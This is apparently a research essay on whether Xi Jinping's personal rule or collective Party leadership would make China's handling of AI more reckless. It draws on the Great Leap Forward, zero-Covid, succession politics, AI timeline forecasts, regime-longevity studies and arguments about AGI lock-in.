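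The other two mechanisms then took effect. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, nearly twice the figure it later accepted. The state based its share on the false reports, which left many villages with too little to eat, and China kept exporting grain in 1959.

The withheld reports are only part of the explanation, because some bad news did get through. Mao tried to moderate the Great Leap Forward in early 1959. That July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about its failures. Mao treated the letter as an attack, had Peng dismissed and began a campaign against "right opportunists" that punished several million people. Officials became more afraid to report shortages, and 1960 was the worst year of the famine. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

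Mao was misinformed in 1958, but he had fair warning by the time he decided in 1959 to press on with the Great Leap Forward, and that decision was reckless. He lost standing as a result, but regained it in the Cultural Revolution.

Mao's colleagues shared some of his enthusiasm, so a committee might have attempted a milder Leap. But the men who had prevented one in 1956 would very probably have stopped the Great Leap Forward sooner. The example also shows that a leader can disable a working check quite easily. Mao did it by humiliating two respected colleagues in front of the others.

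### Zero-Covid, from success to sudden exit

China's zero-Covid policy was extremely cautious at first. After the initial concealment of the outbreak in Wuhan, the government used lockdowns, mass testing and closed borders to stop nearly all transmission. By early 2022 China had reported fewer than 5,000 deaths, while the United States had reported over 800,000. Xi's decision not to reopen early suggests that one-man rule does not always mean a taste for risk.

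The Omicron variant later spread too fast for China's zero-Covid methods. Shanghai, with 25 million people, spent about two months in lockdown in spring 2022. Xi had tied the policy to his own reputation, and he defended it again at the party congress that October. Other leaders had little reason to ask when it should end, since anyone who seemed to be stalling risked a purge.

In late November a fire in Ürümqi, a city under lockdown, killed ten people and set off protests in several cities, where some demonstrators called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of its COVID controls. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose by then, though China had had nearly two years to vaccinate them. Hospitals ran short of beds and pharmacies ran out of fever medicine. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, while several outside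 estimates of deaths that winter are between one and two million.

China's handling of zero-Covid in 2022 fits the warning about erratic policy better than the idea of a leader who loves risk. A better-informed or more constrained government would probably have spent 2022 vaccinating the old and then reopened in stages. But the protests may not have caused the change. Infections were already rising quickly in November, and local governments were running out of money for testing, so the leadership may have given up on a policy that had already failed. Outsiders don't know who proposed the exit or whether anyone argued for a slower one.

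China's overall COVID record is better than the last month of zero-COVID suggests. Even two million deaths would be about 0.14% of China's population, less than half the American rate. Concentrated power made the exit from zero-COVID abrupt, but it had probably saved many lives in 2020.

Zero-Covid suggests that a leader might keep a strict AI policy too long and then abandon it without preparation. Suppose Xi banned automated systems from running hospitals or power grids, then lifted the ban because growth had slowed or an American rival had pulled ahead. Officials would rush to adopt the systems, but few would have spent the ban learning how to test them.

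### A ruler who wants brakes

The best reason to doubt that one-man rule would make the use of AI reckless is that AI may threaten the leader who controls it, whereas nuclear weapons threaten other countries far more than they threaten the leader who owns them. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang said in effect at the World Economic Forum in Davos that China shouldn't invest without limit in AI until it knew what the brakes were. Shih found the remark "extremely revealing". He told Patel that Chinese leaders fear that someone, even inside the Party, will use AI to usurp its power, and that they consider developing the brakes as important as developing AI itself.

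A sole ruler has the most to lose if he misjudges the risks of AI. An insider who took control of a powerful system could remove Xi first and deal with the rest of the Party later. Xi would therefore have strong reasons to limit who can use the best models, demand shutdown procedures and distrust any system whose behaviour he can't predict. A member of a collective leadership has less to fear personally, since he might even be promoted after a coup against the general secretary.

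This argument has two problems. First, a speech at Davos is aimed at foreign governments and investors, so it may reveal little about policy at home. Ding owes his position to Xi, so he probably said nothing Xi disliked, but that doesn't show that Xi shares the fear. Second, Xi's fear of falling behind could easily outweigh his fear of a coup, especially if his advisers told him that the safeguards were ready. Shih also says that Xi cares about technology mainly because he wants to win the competition with the United States, and doubts that Xi understands all the details.

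In 2024 The Strategist described the roles the other way round, with Xi wanting great technological leaps, including military AI that could overcome America's advantage, and the Party slowing him down through its habits of overregulation and "cautious incrementalism". If that is right, the caution comes from the Party, and a stronger Xi would mean less of it.

The second problem is that a ruler's fear mainly protects the ruler. It gives him reason to guard against disloyal engineers, banned content and systems that ignore his orders, but much less reason to worry about a faulty medical model in a poor province, workers who lose their jobs, or foreigners who misuse an open model. He may even prefer a dangerous system to a safe one if the dangerous one is more obedient. A military AI that carried out Xi's orders instantly would reassure him but alarm China's neighbours.

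### Committees that can't decide

Collective leadership has dangers too. Officials also hid bad news when China's leadership was much more collective than it is now. In 2002 and 2003, during the handover from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao, they concealed the new disease SARS for months. The leadership dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor only after a retired military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the number of cases in the city, though it then acted quickly.

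Whether a committee would be more cautious than a single ruler depends on whether safety requires action. In 1958 China would have been safer if nothing had changed, so anyone able to veto the Great Leap Forward would have helped. But AI companies release new models without asking the Politburo, so a dangerous course may continue if the leaders can't agree. A colleague with a veto could then block an attempt to slow or stop an AI system, perhaps because it belongs to a ministry or region he protects.

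An invented example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose each of the seven members of the Standing Committee recognises a dangerous system four times out of five. A leader who decides alone stops it 80% of the time. If the seven judge independently and a majority decides, they stop it about 97% of the time. If all seven must agree to stop it, the figure falls to 21%.

The Party constitution requires majority votes, but Hu's colleagues avoided questioning each other, so their practice was probably closer to the third case. Under Xi the seven votes are not independent. If the other six wait to see what he thinks, the committee will catch no more mistakes than Xi would alone.

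A collective leadership that actually voted would therefore probably be the safest of these arrangements, while one that waited for consensus might be the most dangerous if an AI system had to be stopped within hours. Xi could order the system stopped faster than either kind of collective leadership, but only if someone told him about the problem.

### What officials have done since 2025

Since 2025 Chinese officials have talked about AI risks more often and more specifically. In September 2025 a standards committee that works with the Cyberspace Administration issued a new version of its nonbinding AI safety framework, which covers loss of human control as well as misuse.

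On 23 October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States were both able and obliged to develop and govern AI well together and to keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He also wanted the two countries to discuss rules that could apply worldwide. The statement is consistent with Xi's speech in Shanghai that July, but it commits China to little, because Wang named no test or limit that others could check. It is better evidence that Beijing wants to look responsible than that it has accepted any restraint.

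Testing rules are stronger evidence, because companies have to spend money to follow them. A national standard on generative AI services that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks for companies to check. The first eight are kinds of content that violate core socialist values, including calls to overthrow the state. The others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct, the rights of individuals, and accuracy in sensitive services. The list does not include the risk of a system escaping its operators' control.

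This is roughly the caution that Shih's account predicts, with the Party's own safety first. But the tests miss the danger he thinks worries the leadership most, because companies still need no licence for models they use only internally. The Party can also watch these companies through their Party committees or the security ministries, but an insider who wanted to use an unreleased model against the leadership would be working in the part of the industry where regulators require the fewest tests.

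## Will Xi still rule when transformative AI arrives?

Xi's fears and ambitions affect how China uses AI only while he is in office. Transformative AI here means AI that can do most of the work skilled people now do, with correspondingly large effects on economic, political and military power. If it arrives after Xi has left office, someone else will decide whether to use it for himself or for the Party. Xi was born in June 1953, so he will be 74 at the Party congress in autumn 2027, 79 at the one due in 2032 and 84 at the one in 2037.

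### A fourth term and no heir

Almost everyone who follows Chinese politics expects Xi to get a fourth term in 2027, which would keep him in office until 2032. Sylvie Zhuang calls it "all but certain" in CNN's *Key Chinese Communist Party figure placed under corruption probe as purge escalates*. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish China specialist quoted by Infobae, thinks the lack of a successor makes a fourth term more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

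The lack of an heir also bears on whether Xi will step down in 2032. Hu Jintao spent ten years on the Standing Committee before he took over, and Xi spent five. If the Party followed either pattern, anyone succeeding Xi in 2032 would have to join the committee by 2027. Buckley notes in *In China, a forbidden question looms, who leads after Xi?* (New York Times, October 2025) that Xi was 54 when he joined, while the current members are in their sixties or older. Shih told Buckley that even the officials in line for promotion in 2027 are probably too old to succeed Xi. Ríos names Ding Xuexiang, who will be about 70 in 2032, as someone to watch, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him.

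The Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* (2024) explains why a strong leader might avoid naming an heir. Once Xi does, officials have a reason to please the heir as well as him. The heir's friends gain influence, and the senior men Xi passed over lose it. If Xi chooses an outsider to avoid favouring one ally, all his allies may feel threatened. In a crisis, opponents who could not otherwise agree on a replacement would have one ready. The heir might also change once he has power, as Xi did. Few people had realised how ambitious Xi was when the Party picked him.

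Past successions in China give Xi little encouragement to choose an heir. Mao turned on two heirs, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, and Deng dismissed two of his own protégés, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Jiang Zemin supported Xi's rise, and Xi then destroyed much of Jiang's influence.

Waiting is also risky. An heir chosen late has less time to win allies in the army and the Party apparatus, so he is likely to be weak. Mao settled on Hua Guofeng only five months before he died, and Deng had pushed Hua aside within about two years. If Xi chooses nobody, his followers will probably fight over the job. Chun Han Wong, whose book *Party of One* the Asia Society discusses, therefore thinks Xi has good reason to arrange an orderly succession, which could protect his family and policies. That incentive grows as Xi gets older, but the danger of a rival begins as soon as he names an heir, so he can always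 find a reason to wait another year.

### The fall of Chen Jining

On 24 November 2026, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced that the discipline authorities suspected Chen of severe violations. He was 62, an environmental scientist with a doctorate from Imperial College London, and had been a university president, environment minister and mayor of Beijing. Of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022, he was the fourth to come under investigation.

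Chen's post made the news more important. According to Trivium China's *Turmoil at the Top*, Chen's four immediate predecessors as Shanghai's Party secretary, including Xi, all joined the Standing Committee, and Trivium had expected Chen to join it in 2027. Taisu Zhang, a professor at Yale, thought the congress was very unlikely to name an heir, but that Chen was the most likely choice if it did, according to El Español's *Una nueva purga en el Partido Comunista agita China* (2026).

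Yang Jianli, an exiled Chinese activist, argues in *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum* (2026) and in comments to VOA for *China investigates Shanghai Party chief in latest blow to political elite* that Xi cannot allow another centre of power to emerge, so anyone seen as a successor becomes a target. He may be right, but Chen's fall is weak evidence for this, because many officials whom nobody considered an heir have fallen in the same campaign. Trivium points out that prosecutors had charged Ma Xingrui, another fallen Politburo member, with bribery earlier that month, so corruption alone may now be enough to end a career at this level. The evidence would be stronger if the discipline authorities went on to remove the next few officials whom outsiders called heirs at a higher rate than their colleagues.

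The leadership also seems not to have had a replacement ready. The Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao, cited by United Daily News on 2 December, noted that for thirty years the leadership had immediately replaced fallen regional chiefs of Politburo rank. This time it had still named nobody after a week. Outsiders will call whoever gets the job a possible heir too, which may make the job less attractive than it used to be.

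### Officials born in the 1970s

Xi's successor may well be someone who now runs a province or ministry. In August 2026 the leadership picked Zhu Zhongming, a former vice-minister of finance born in 1972, as Shanghai's next mayor, according to Herald Economy's *中 경제수도 상하이 시장에 ‘1972년생’ 주중밍 내정…세대교체 속도* (2026). Some observers took this as a sign that Beijing was preparing him for the top leadership.

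The Chinese writer Deng Yuwen disagrees in a Foreign Policy article republished by Fakti.bg, arguing that Zhu was only one of many. In September and October the leadership also replaced the Party secretaries of several provinces and moved younger officials into position to become governors, including Guo Ningning (born 1970) in Fujian and Zhuge Yujie (born 1971) in Qinghai. Officials born between 1964 and 1969 increasingly run the provincial Party committees, and those born in the 1970s run the provincial governments beneath them.

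Deng Yuwen expects Xi to serve two more terms, until about 2037, and to build a group of candidates to succeed him without choosing among them. He thinks the most likely candidates were born between 1967 and 1975, which would make them 62 to 70 in 2037. Hu and Xi were both 59 when they took over. Deng Yuwen suggests that Xi might prefer an older successor, who would have less time and inclination to abandon Xi's policies. Shih also expects a group of candidates, and thinks they will engage in low-grade power struggles with one another.

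Xi will find these people harder to judge than his present colleagues. He knows many of the men around him from Fujian, Zhejiang or Shanghai, but he left the provinces in 2007, when someone born in 1972 was 35. Wang Hsin-hsien, a Taiwanese scholar of the Party, told Buckley that Xi is highly distrustful of officials he has only indirect ties to, and that this will matter more as he ages.

Outsiders have a poor record of guessing the heir. In 2017 a Foreign Policy article claimed that Xi had chosen Chen Min'er, who has still not reached the Standing Committee. Whether anyone in his fifties joins that committee in 2027 will be a more useful sign than speculation about names. If nobody does, a handover in 2032 on the old pattern will be very unlikely.

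### How Xi could leave

| Way of leaving | What the rules provide | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The Central Committee elects a new general secretary. No rule sets a date | Hu Jintao in 2012 |
| Death | The same election for the Party post. The vice-president becomes president | Mao in 1976 |
| Incapacity | No clear procedure for replacing him in the Party | Mao's last months |
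| Removal | The Central Committee could elect somebody else, though every member must uphold Xi as core | Zhao Ziyang in 1989 |

Retirement would be the simplest outcome legally, but Xi could leave one post and keep another, as Jiang did. If he gave up the general secretaryship but kept command of the army, he might still decide how China used AI. He seems to prefer formal office, though, and he has tried to stop retired leaders from interfering.

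If Xi died or became too ill to work, nobody would have clear authority under the Party's rules to start choosing his successor. The Politburo convenes the plenum that elects the general secretary, but the general secretary convenes the Politburo. The Asia Society suggests that Cai Qi, who runs both the Secretariat and the General Office, might argue that the Secretariat can convene the Politburo. Cai would probably also hear about Xi's health before his colleagues did.

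Very few votes might then be enough to choose China's ruler. A plenum needs a majority of the Central Committee's full members, or 103 of the original 205. On the Asia Society's reading of the Committee's working rules, half of those present could pass a decision, so 52 people could in theory decide. They would have to include the 13 Politburo members needed to call the plenum. The purges have lowered these numbers, and 11 or 12 Politburo members might now be able to call one, depending on whether Chen Jining still counts. In practice, the group would also need the support of the army, the police and the propaganda system.

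The succession rule is clearer for the state presidency, which passes to the vice-president under Article 84 of the state constitution if it falls vacant. The job is largely ceremonial, though the new president could perhaps delay appointments or decrees while the contest for real power continued in the Party.

The Asia Society thought in 2024 that officials connected to Fujian were best placed to use force in a succession struggle, partly because He Weidong and Miao Hua sat on the Central Military Commission. Both have since been removed. With only Xi and Zhang Shengmin left on the commission, it is hard to say who would command the army's loyalty if Xi died tomorrow.

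Xi looks least likely to be removed while he is healthy. Ajirotutu and colleagues write that the Party has not permanently brought down a supreme leader since 1949, though several second-ranking men have fallen. That is true only if Hua Guofeng doesn't count as a supreme leader, but the Asia Society treats him as one. Zhao Ziyang's dismissal by a plenum doesn't contradict the claim, because Deng held the real power at the time. Hua and Zhao were both much weaker than Xi is.

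Milan Svolik found that insiders brought down two-thirds of the dictators who were deposed, and Yuhua Wang found that elites killed or forced out almost 60% of the Chinese emperors who did not die naturally while in power. Both percentages leave out rulers who died naturally in power, so they show who removes rulers but not how often rulers are removed.

### When might transformative AI arrive?

Forecasters disagree more about AI than China specialists do about Xi, partly because their forecasts cover different kinds of AI. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has forecasts for two kinds of general AI. In late July 2026, its median date for "weakly general" AI was August 2028. To qualify, a system has to pass a conversation test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and play an old video game. It could do all that without changing the economy much.

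About 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system." To qualify, a system must pass as human in a long conversation with experts trying to expose it, answer hard questions in many subjects, write programs, and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. That is closer to transformative AI, but a system might pass these tests in a laboratory years before ministries and armies could use it widely.

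The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and people with a strong record of accurate prediction for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), using a much more demanding definition. Its artificial general intelligence must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would judge this to have arrived before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the accurate forecasters. The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Transformative AI also needs to do only most skilled work, so it would probably arrive before AI that could do all of it better than nearly everybody.

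The AI Futures Project publishes some of the best-known forecasts of early transformative AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which would make tasks six to eight times longer each year. This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but the tasks are mostly in software, and a government also needs AI that can handle work with no clear test of success.

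### Putting the two calendars together

For each year, the chance that transformative AI arrives then and finds Xi in office is:

chance AI arrives that year × chance Xi is still in office at the end of it

Adding the results for each year gives the total. Multiplying the two chances assumes that AI's arrival makes Xi neither more nor less likely to be in office.

The fast case treats the Metaculus date for general AI as the date of transformative AI. A median gives only the halfway point, so the calculation also assumes that the chance of arrival is the same each year until AI arrives. A chance of 11.3% a year gives even odds by October 2032. The slow case uses the estimates of the Institute's experts, an 80% chance by 2100 with half of that, about 40%, by 2050. A chance of 2.1% a year fits both figures quite well.

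The assumptions about Xi are rougher. His chance of dying is 3.5% in 2027 and is multiplied by 1.1 each year after that. These round numbers are meant to approximate the death rates of Chinese men his age, but they don't come from an official life table. They give him about a 56% chance of living to the end of 2036. Incapacity or removal adds a risk of 1% a year. His chances of retiring are assumed to be 5% at the 2027 congress, 20% at the 2032 congress and 50% at the 2037 congress. He is assumed to have left by the 2042 congress, when he would be 89.

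In the fast case, for example, AI has a 10.0% chance of arriving in 2028 and Xi has an 86.4% chance of still being in office at the end of that year. Multiplying them gives 8.7%. The table sums these results in five-year blocks, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Years | Xi in office at the end | Fast: AI arrives | Fast: AI arrives under Xi | Slow: AI arrives | Slow: AI arrives under Xi |
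|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–31 | 73% | 45% | 37% | 10% | 8% |
| 2032–36 | 39% | 25% | 12% | 9% | 4% |
| 2037–41 | 10% | 14% | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Total | | 83% | 51% | 27% | 14% |

Xi has about an even chance of ruling when transformative AI arrives if the Metaculus forecasters are right, and about one chance in seven if the Institute's experts are. Most of that chance comes from AI arriving before 2032. Even in the fast case, if AI arrives in the late 2030s, somebody else will probably be in charge.

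Changing the assumptions about Xi matters much less than changing the forecast. Suppose the best medical care in China halves his death rate, and he stays until 2037, as Deng Yuwen expects, and then retires. The total rises from 51% to 60% in the fast case and from 14% to 16% in the slow one. If he were instead certain to retire at the 2032 congress, the totals would fall to 37% and 8%. Good care seems to help, since Deng Xiaoping lived to 92 and Jiang to 96, but Li Keqiang died at 68, a few months after stepping down as premier.

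The forecasts are also for the first such system anywhere, which may not be Chinese. If China got its own two years later, a gap chosen only for illustration, the fast total would fall to 41% and the slow one to 10%. The gap could be shorter if Chinese companies copied the advance quickly, or longer if they were short of advanced chips.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the length of Xi's rule is independent of when transformative AI arrives. AI that reduced his dependence on officials would make him harder to remove, and weaker systems might already be protecting him before transformative AI exists. Better medicine might keep him alive longer. These effects would raise the chance that he still rules when transformative AI arrives. But fast automation could also cause mass unemployment or a disastrous accident, for which his colleagues might blame him. US–China competition could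 affect both how long he rules and when transformative AI arrives, since a war over Taiwan might end his rule and would probably disrupt the supply of chips.

Xi could influence what transformative AI does even if he has died or left office by the time it arrives. He could decide who controls the data centres, what values models must uphold and whose orders military systems follow. His successor would inherit those decisions but could change most of them. In the slow case, Xi is much more likely to influence transformative AI through these early decisions than by ruling when it arrives, because there is about a 73% chance that it arrives after 2041 or not at all.

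## How long AI-enabled rule would last under a leader or a Party

Even if Xi's successors change his AI policies, the Party could stay in power for decades, as it did after abandoning much of what Mao wanted. There is good historical evidence on how long regimes last, but much less on whether a leader could make his aims permanent.

### How long dictatorships have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, dates the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime ends when a different group takes over, even if the country remains a dictatorship. Iran's clerical government therefore counts as a different regime from the shah's monarchy it replaced, but as a single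 regime under two Supreme Leaders.

The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median personalist regime eight. Dominant-party regimes, in which a party controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces, typically lasted about 23 years, which was also the median length of a country's unbroken periods of dictatorship. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, a personalist regime would have about an 18% chance of surviving another 20 years, and a party regime about 55%.

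By these definitions, China was a dominant-party regime in 2010, when the data end. It has now lasted 77 years, more than three times the median for its type. Coders might well move it towards the personalist type now, but that would be a poor reason to expect it to collapse within eight years, because many personalist rulers never had a strong party and Xi inherited one that had governed for 63 years.

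A ruling party doesn't guarantee a regime's survival, though. Only five of 16 communist regimes in place in 1988 survived, including China's. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that regular multiparty elections can strengthen a ruling party's bargaining position against a dictator. China holds no such elections, so its Party lacks that protection against Xi.

### When the leader dies in office

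Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that a ruler's death seldom brings down the regime. Their summary of the evidence, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016), covers all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

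Part of that gap is unsurprising, because people who revolt are often trying to end the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also point out that a leader who dies in office leaves behind allies who had chosen to support him. Those allies would risk their own privileges by fighting over the succession, so they tend to unite behind a successor.

Highly personalised dictatorships collapsed after the leader's death in 22% of cases, compared with 6% for institutionalised ones. These percentages probably rest on few collapses, since only about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year. China's strong Party puts it nearer the institutionalised group, and even at the 22% rate, the Party would have a 78% chance of surviving Xi's death.

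Xi's policies would be less secure. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) studied the 123 non-monarchical regimes that were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. It found that repression tended to ease in the five years after a leader left, most of all when he was a personalist who had ruled for 20 years or more. Repression usually rises late in a long reign, so the easing may just be a return to normal. If China followed this pattern, Xi's successors would probably keep his surveillance systems but use them less harshly for a time.

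### What written succession rules change

Anne Meng, an American political scientist, doubts that a ruling party is enough to ensure a peaceful succession and thinks constitutional rules matter more. Her *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* used data on autocratic successions from 1946 to 2015 and found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful one. Her *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) explains that a good succession rule must make a coup against the incumbent less likely, so that he can leave safely, and give the designated successor enough power to take over.

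Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares Tanzania with Guinea under Sékou Touré. Tanzanian presidents appointed senior party figures to the vice-presidency and seldom replaced them, so everyone knew who came next. When President John Magufuli died in 2021, his vice-president took over, as the constitution required. Touré also had a ruling party but faced very few constraints, and the army seized power within days of his death in 1984.

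By Meng's standard, China is in a weak position, because the only top post with a designated successor is the largely ceremonial presidency. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz would still expect the Party to stay in power. China's only relevant case is Mao's death in 1976, after which the Party kept power but some of its leaders arrested others within a month.

### Which causes of breakdown AI could weaken

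Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's 2022 study also shows how leaders who have ruled for at least 20 years lose power. Xi would join this group in late 2032. Since the Cold War, 31% of such leaders have died in office, while revolts have removed 24% and coups 10%. Among the personalist leaders in the group, 40% died in office, revolts removed 20% and civil war removed 13%. A regime can survive the loss of its leader, and AI would affect each of these dangers differently.

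AI could probably help a leader most against revolt. The elite generally agreed to use repression under long-serving leaders who died in office, but some members often refused under leaders who fell. Policing more automated than today's facial recognition would make a leader less dependent on his colleagues' agreement. It would not remove people's grievances, and mass unemployment could create new ones.

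Elite splits are harder to prevent. In Burkina Faso, a former loyalist of Blaise Compaoré founded what became the country's largest opposition party several years before protests drove Compaoré from power in 2014. China's leaders already prevent anyone from openly founding an opposition party. AI could help them detect private meetings and payments, though probably not hidden doubts. A collective leadership that limited such monitoring of its own members would be more vulnerable to splits than a sole ruler.

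Coups are already rare against leaders who have held power for decades. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) explains that personalist leaders are most vulnerable early, before they have purged their rivals. AI would therefore add less to Xi's safety than to a new leader's, if the new leader took control of the monitoring systems before his rivals did.

AI might make military defeat less likely, but China's rivals have AI too. Nuclear weapons already make an invasion of China unlikely. A lost war over Taiwan would be a greater danger, because it could turn the elite and the public against the leadership at the same time. One-man rule may raise the risk of such a war, since personalist leaders start more conflicts.

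Of these causes, AI affects succession least, unless better medicine postpones it. However, AI might help to enforce a succession rule. Fewsmith objected that nobody outside the contest could enforce China's succession customs. Engineers could build military and police systems that obey only the general secretary elected by the Central Committee. These systems would ignore an heir who tried to take power early and obey him once he was elected, which would do both of the jobs Meng describes.

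But a leader strong enough to install such a system could have engineers rewrite it. The system would also need clearer rules for electing a new leader than the Party has now.

### The argument for lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove all of these causes of change at once. They claim that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years or more.

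Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, had used the same idea in a series on his blog, Cold Takes. In the post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper partly fills that gap.

The argument needs five premises, and some are easier for one man to meet than for a party.

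| Premise | For one man | For the Party |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can record the aims and preserve them exactly | He can store his texts, but they won't cover everything | It revises its constitution at nearly every congress |
| AI can do all the work of keeping the regime in power | Essential, because his allies will die or change their minds | Helpful, but the Party can recruit new people |
| The AI systems never drift from the aims | Nobody alive could confirm what he meant | Committees could correct drift or cause it |
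| Nobody inside can change the instructions | He must lock out his successors | Its leaders must lock out their own successors |
| No outside power can defeat the regime | China would have to be safe from every rival | The same |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman dispute the first premise. Computers can keep many copies of a file and use them to repair errors in one another, so a set of goals need not decay as human memories do. They also suggest that AI systems could consult a detailed digital model of the founder's mind in cases the written goals don't cover, if engineers learn to make such a model.

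Human officials change their views as they age, but operators could correct drift in an AI system by restoring it from a saved copy or having several copies check each other's decisions. If engineers failed to give the system the right goals to begin with, these methods would preserve the mistake.

The last premise fits China's situation least. In the paper's clearest case, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. China would have to reach a similar position alone, against rivals with their own AI and nuclear weapons.

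The historical median life of 23 years implies a risk of collapse of about 3% a year. For a regime to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, AI would have to cut that risk to about 0.07% a year, more than 40 times lower. Suppose five causes contributed equally to the 3% and AI eliminated four of them. The risk would fall to about 0.6% a year and the median life would rise to about 115 years, which is far short of a thousand but would still matter greatly to the people living under the regime.

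### Obeying a leader who has died

China has already tried following a dead leader's instructions. In February 1977, five months after Mao's death, official newspapers published a promise to uphold whatever decisions he had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. The "two whatevers", as this policy was known, suited Hua Guofeng, whose claim to lead rested on Mao's choice of him. Deng opposed it, and the Party had abandoned it by the end of 1978. Only living people with power could carry out Mao's instructions, and Hua lost that power.

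Suppose Mao had left AI systems that monitored officials, guarded the army's weapons, and rejected changes after his death. Deng could not have won just by persuading his colleagues. He would also have needed the engineers to alter the systems, or somebody to cut off their electricity.

For a long time, AI systems that carried out a leader's orders after his death would still depend on people. Engineers and technicians would have to maintain the systems, and others would have to pay them, so either group could stop. Some would want to keep the systems running because their own positions depended on them. They would also have to decide what the dead leader's orders meant in new circumstances, which would let them rule in his name, as Hua Guofeng tried to do after Mao died. The systems would need none of these people only if they could make their own chips, run their own power stations and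 defend both.

Even then, old instructions could do great harm. If Xi had ordered such a system in 2020 to stop every chain of COVID-19 infection, it would have kept locking down cities after Omicron made the task hopeless. Xi abandoned the policy, badly and late, but a system that answered only to a dead leader could not have changed course unless that leader had foreseen the need.

Xi's colleagues would have strong reasons to prevent the army's AI systems from obeying only him, because his death would then leave the systems without a commander. The leadership would therefore want a way to transfer control. But an heir who could command the systems could probably also order engineers to change them.

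A more realistic kind of lock-in would have AI systems obey the heir except on a few specific orders, such as deleting Xi Thought from official models or opening certain archives. It is much easier to build AI that refuses a short list of orders than AI that governs from a dead leader's writings. An heir could still get around these limits by buying new systems, unless the old ones controlled purchasing.

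### Why successors and parties change their aims

Successors have often undone arrangements that leaders thought were safe. Nursultan Nazarbayev ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years before passing the presidency to a chosen ally, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019, but he kept the chairmanship of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful figures linked to him. Nazarbayev was still alive to defend his position, but a leader who relied on AI to preserve his arrangements after his death would not be.

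Jiang, Xi and Xie reach a similar conclusion in *In the Shadows of Great Men*, which compares a broader set of autocratic leaders and estimates their power from how books mention them. They argue that ageing leaders' efforts to manage the succession restrain their successors, but not permanently. AI could make that restraint last longer by monitoring the heir after the leader's death, but the heir would have strong reason to take control of the monitoring system first.

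A party changes its aims more quietly, by reinterpreting them. The Chinese Party's constitution still calls communism its ultimate goal, yet the Party has formally admitted private entrepreneurs since 2002. Engineers could train AI to uphold the same text, but each new leadership would decide what the text meant, as cyberspace regulators do now with core socialist values. The aim a party could most easily lock in is its monopoly on power, because every generation of its leaders benefits from it.

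Locking in much more than that might shorten the Party's rule. China and Vietnam both kept communist rule after 1989 while opening their economies, and rising incomes probably helped both regimes survive. North Korea's regime also survived with far less reform, so flexibility isn't essential, but its people suffered famine and poverty as a result of that rigidity.
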